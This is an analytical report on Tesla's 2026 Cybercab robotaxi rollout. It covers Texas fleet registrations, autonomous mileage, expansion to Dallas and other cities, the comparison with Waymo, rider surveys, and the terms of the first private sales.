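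The number carrying passengers at any moment is smaller still, and only Tesla knows it. September's 45 Cybercabs therefore can't be compared directly with the 20 unsupervised cars that Robotaxi Tracker listed in Austin in June, which were Model Ys that people had seen in service.

| Date | Cybercabs | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | 45 | Registered in Texas |
| 10 September | about 38 | Serving Austin, worked back from Tesla's October statement |
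| 10 October | more than 300 | Serving Austin, according to Tesla |
| 10 October | 319 | Registered in Texas |
| Late October | 573 | Registered in Texas |
| 17 November | 773 | Registered in Texas |
| 26 November | 1,107 | Registered in Texas |
| 29 November | 518 | Seen by riders at least once |

Tesla announced on 10 October that more than 300 Cybercabs were serving Austin, an eightfold increase in 30 days. That implies about 38 cars on 10 September, which is plausible because Tesla had registered 45 a week earlier. The October figure also fits the state list, and would mean that Tesla had put at least 94 percent of its registered Cybercabs into service. That share is too high to be on the road at once, since some cars are always charging or being cleaned, so Tesla was probably counting every car assigned to the service.

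The larger fleet should have made a Cybercab easier to get. If 300 were available and scattered at random over the 160 square miles where the app accepted bookings, the nearest would be about 0.4 miles away on average, compared with 0.9 miles for 45 cars. But Tesla left trips, paid miles and hours in service out of its announcement, so the fleet count doesn't show how much the cars were used.

Tesla adds cars to the list in large batches, so the list is a poor guide to how fast the service grew from week to week. The number of Cybercabs stayed at 573 from late October until 17 November, when Tesla added 200 in one afternoon, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). It added another 285 on 26 November. The two batches made up 44 percent of all the Cybercabs registered by then.

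Riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 cars, or 47 percent, by the time of Hale's article. The newest 285 had been on the list for only three days, and the share is 63 percent without them. Some of the unlogged cars may have been waiting to enter service, and riders may have missed others. Hale wrote for a little-known technology site, but the total is consistent with Tesla's statement on 3 December that it had more than 1,000 Cybercabs in Texas.

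The Texas list may not cover every Cybercab in use. The photograph in eNCA's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026) shows one on a highway in Hayward, California, on 4 October, though Tesla offered no Cybercab rides in that state.

### Miles driven

According to Tesla's third-quarter results, published on 21 October, Robotaxi cars had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometers (about 2 million miles) without a monitor by the end of September, eight times the total a quarter earlier (苏, 2026, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*). The total was 1 million miles on launch night, so Tesla added about as many unsupervised miles in less than four weeks as in the previous seven months.

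These totals combine Cybercabs and Model Ys, and Tesla doesn't seem to have published separate mileage for the Cybercab. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin without a monitor in the week ending 18 October. If 300 Cybercabs had driven all of those miles, each would have averaged about 210 miles a day. The real average was lower because Model Ys were also working in the city.

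Miles without a monitor aren't the same as paid miles either, since a taxi also has to drive to its next passenger.

At the annual shareholder meeting on 3 December, Tesla said its fleet had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles, according to Modern Robotics' *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). If that means miles without a monitor, the cars had averaged almost 900,000 a week since the end of September. The average would be lower if "autonomous" also includes miles with an employee on board, which made up most of the 2.4 million paid miles Robotaxi had covered by the end of June. Musk also told the meeting that he knew of "zero injuries", a claim nobody outside Tesla has audited.

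### Other cities

Kothari reported that Dallas became the second city with Cybercab rides on 19 November. Elluswamy had announced the plan on the October earnings call. The weekend before the launch, a video showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot and a nearby truck loaded with more. At least some of the 200 cars Tesla registered on 17 November were probably for Dallas, although a registration doesn't show where a car will operate.

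Tesla had already built up a busy Model Y service in Dallas. Its cars there drove 608,130 miles without a monitor between 22 January and 18 October, more than in any city except Austin, according to IT之家. On 11 November Tesla began running them around the clock.

By then Robotaxi served eight cities in Texas and Florida. Riders in Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando and Tampa could still get only a Model Y. Kothari said the service was concentrated in the two states because their lighter regulation lets Tesla add cars and enlarge its zones faster than elsewhere.

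Miami is the next market, and Modern Robotics cited local reports that Cybercab rides would begin there on 10 December. Musk named Las Vegas and Arizona as the markets after that.

Tesla has far more factory capacity than it has used for these cities. All the Cybercabs registered in Texas by late November equal a little over three days' production at the listed rate of 125,000 a year, so the factory was very likely running far below that rate. Tesla plans to stop making its Cybertruck pickup in Austin by the end of summer 2027 to make room for more Cybercabs. It also announced a 3-billion-euro expansion of its Berlin site, including a plant that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029.

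Musk plans to have two million Cybercabs in the United States and aims in the long term to build one every ten seconds. At 125,000 a year, building two million would take 16 years. Kothari advised skepticism about the number because of Tesla's record of missed targets.

### The comparison with Waymo

Waymo was far ahead of Tesla nationally but only about level with it in Texas. The table uses the latest figures for each measure, so their dates often differ.

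| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars in the US, early September | more than 200 | more than 4,000 |
| Driverless cars registered in Texas, 17 November | 1,507 | 1,321 |
| US cities with rides | 8, plus the Bay Area with drivers | 11 or 14 |
| Miles a week without a human driver or monitor | 558,000 (best week up to 18 October) | 3.9 million (average, April to June) |

The Associated Press counted 14 Waymo cities in a September report carried by ABC News, while Agence France-Presse counted 11 in a November report carried by eNCA. Waymo is unlikely to have left three cities in between, so one agency may have included cities where Waymo was testing or admitting only some riders.

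Tesla first passed Waymo in the number of cars registered in Texas on 10 November, lost the lead, and regained it with the batch of 17 November, when it had 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys. The lead is weak evidence of which service carried more people, because Tesla seems to drive each registered car fewer miles. Even if all of the 558,000 miles in its best October week had been in Texas, they would come to about 800 per registered car. Waymo's spring average was roughly 1,000 miles a week per car when divided among the 4,000 cars it had by September, and higher for the smaller fleet it had in spring.

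In October, an X user posted a chart showing Tesla ahead in Austin, with 438,000 miles in a week against 406,000 for Waymo. Musk replied that it "was never a real contest". The chart came from Robotaxi Tracker, which takes its mileage from the companies' own reports. Lambert objected that the chart compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

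He was right about the chart. Waymo would have needed to grow only 8 percent in Austin after the spring to match Tesla. But Tesla's Austin mileage had risen 30 percent in a single week, and Tesla registered hundreds more Cybercabs over the next month. Even if Musk spoke too soon, Tesla had probably overtaken Waymo in Austin by late November.

His claim had no support nationally. Waymo drove about seven times as many miles as Tesla each week, and its operations in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles each covered more miles than Tesla's whole network. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles since 2020. Ride counts would better measure how many people each service carried, but Tesla doesn't seem to have published a weekly count, so miles are the nearest substitute.

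### Whether Americans want to ride

Both companies face public reluctance to ride in driverless cars. In a Pew Research Center survey in February 2026, seven in ten US adults said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable riding in one, ABC News reported. Another 16 percent would be somewhat comfortable, and 7 percent very or extremely comfortable. The polling firm Gallup found in 2025 that doubts about the safety of driverless cars had grown over several years.

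Pew asked about driverless cars in general. People may be warier of a Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or brake pedal. But some people who expect to be uncomfortable might change their minds after a ride.

Public opinion probably didn't limit the Austin service in its first months. In a city of about a million people, even 7 percent of adults is tens of thousands of potential riders, enough to keep a few hundred two-seaters busy. Public opinion will matter more if Tesla builds millions of Cybercabs.

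### From fleet car to private car

Until October, Tesla had invited only fleet buyers and business partners to express interest, through the form it published on launch day. On the 21 October earnings call, Lars Moravy told investors that the company was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. Every car built so far was going into Tesla's own fleet. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that Moravy described the first deliveries as a small start from which Tesla would learn about ownership and fleet management.

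Musk then lowered expectations. Hogan reports in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon* that Tesla would own the great majority of Cybercabs and that the first private buyers would more or less be beta testers.

On Friday 13 November, Tesla announced on X that it was inviting "select customers" to buy a Cybercab for personal use. The image in Tesla's post showed a price of $29,990, plus $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription", and estimated delivery in December, according to the Reuters report carried in Claims Journal's *Tesla Invites Select Customers to Buy Cybercab for Personal Use* (2026). Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*, reports that buyers also pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit and that the purchase price includes the first month of the subscription.

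The $29,990 price is ten dollars below the $30,000 limit Musk promised in 2024. But the car doesn't work without the subscription, which would cost an owner $17,641 over five years and bring the total to $47,631 before taxes, insurance and electricity.

At about $1.41 a mile, the average on Joe Tegtmeyer's long trip in September, that money would pay for nearly 34,000 miles of rides, or about 6,800 miles a year for five years. An owner could recover part of the money by selling the car, though nobody knows what a used Cybercab will be worth. For someone who rides only a few miles a day, hailing a Cybercab would very likely be cheaper than owning one.

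At the December shareholder meeting, Musk told investors that Tesla would sell "a few" Cybercabs that month and larger numbers in 2027. Levin writes in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says* that this would be the first sale to the public of a self-driving car with no steering wheel or pedals. No completed delivery had been reported by early December.

### What an owner could do with it

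Elluswamy wrote on X that privately owned Cybercabs would work unsupervised everywhere Robotaxi does. An owner could choose a destination and be driven there, as long as the trip stayed inside one of Tesla's zones. Taken literally, his statement means a buyer in Houston could use a Cybercab there even though Tesla's own Houston taxis were still Model Ys. The buyer could not ride it from Houston to Austin, because the land between the cities is outside both zones.

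Owners couldn't take over the driving at the edge of a service zone, so a car couldn't reach a home outside it. Even an address inside a zone might be a problem, because Tesla hasn't said whether the areas closed to its taxis would also be closed to private cars.

Dow called the Cybercab useless to a private buyer because it would have neither a steering wheel nor software able to drive it unsupervised. Elluswamy's later statement answers the software objection for people who live and travel inside a zone, but the car would still have no steering wheel. A Model Y owner can drive anywhere and use FSD under supervision, and Tesla told investors on the October call that it expected to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars by the middle of 2027. If it meets that date, a Model Y will do most of what a Cybercab does and can also leave the zone. The Cybercab would then appeal mainly to people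 who can't drive or don't want to, a group Tesla had in mind when it advertised the car's ease of use for disabled people.

An owner also can't free a stuck Cybercab without Tesla's remote staff. Musk told shareholders that the company hadn't finished the software that would let owners do so. Tesla's staff could help the first few buyers, but that would be harder with thousands of private cars.

Owners will have to wait longer to earn money with the car. Musk described a future network that they could join and leave, comparing it to Uber and Airbnb, but gave no starting date. Until it opens, owners can save on fares by using a Cybercab for their own trips, but they can't charge passengers. When an investor at the meeting asked about owning a Cybercab, Musk warned that "the taxi life is a hard life", because passengers sometimes do unpleasant things in the cars.

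Buyers would also take on some of the legal risk from NHTSA's unfinished audit. A recall would cover privately owned cars as well as Tesla's own. Taxi passengers could take a Model Y in the meantime, but an owner might be left with a car that Tesla had told them not to use.
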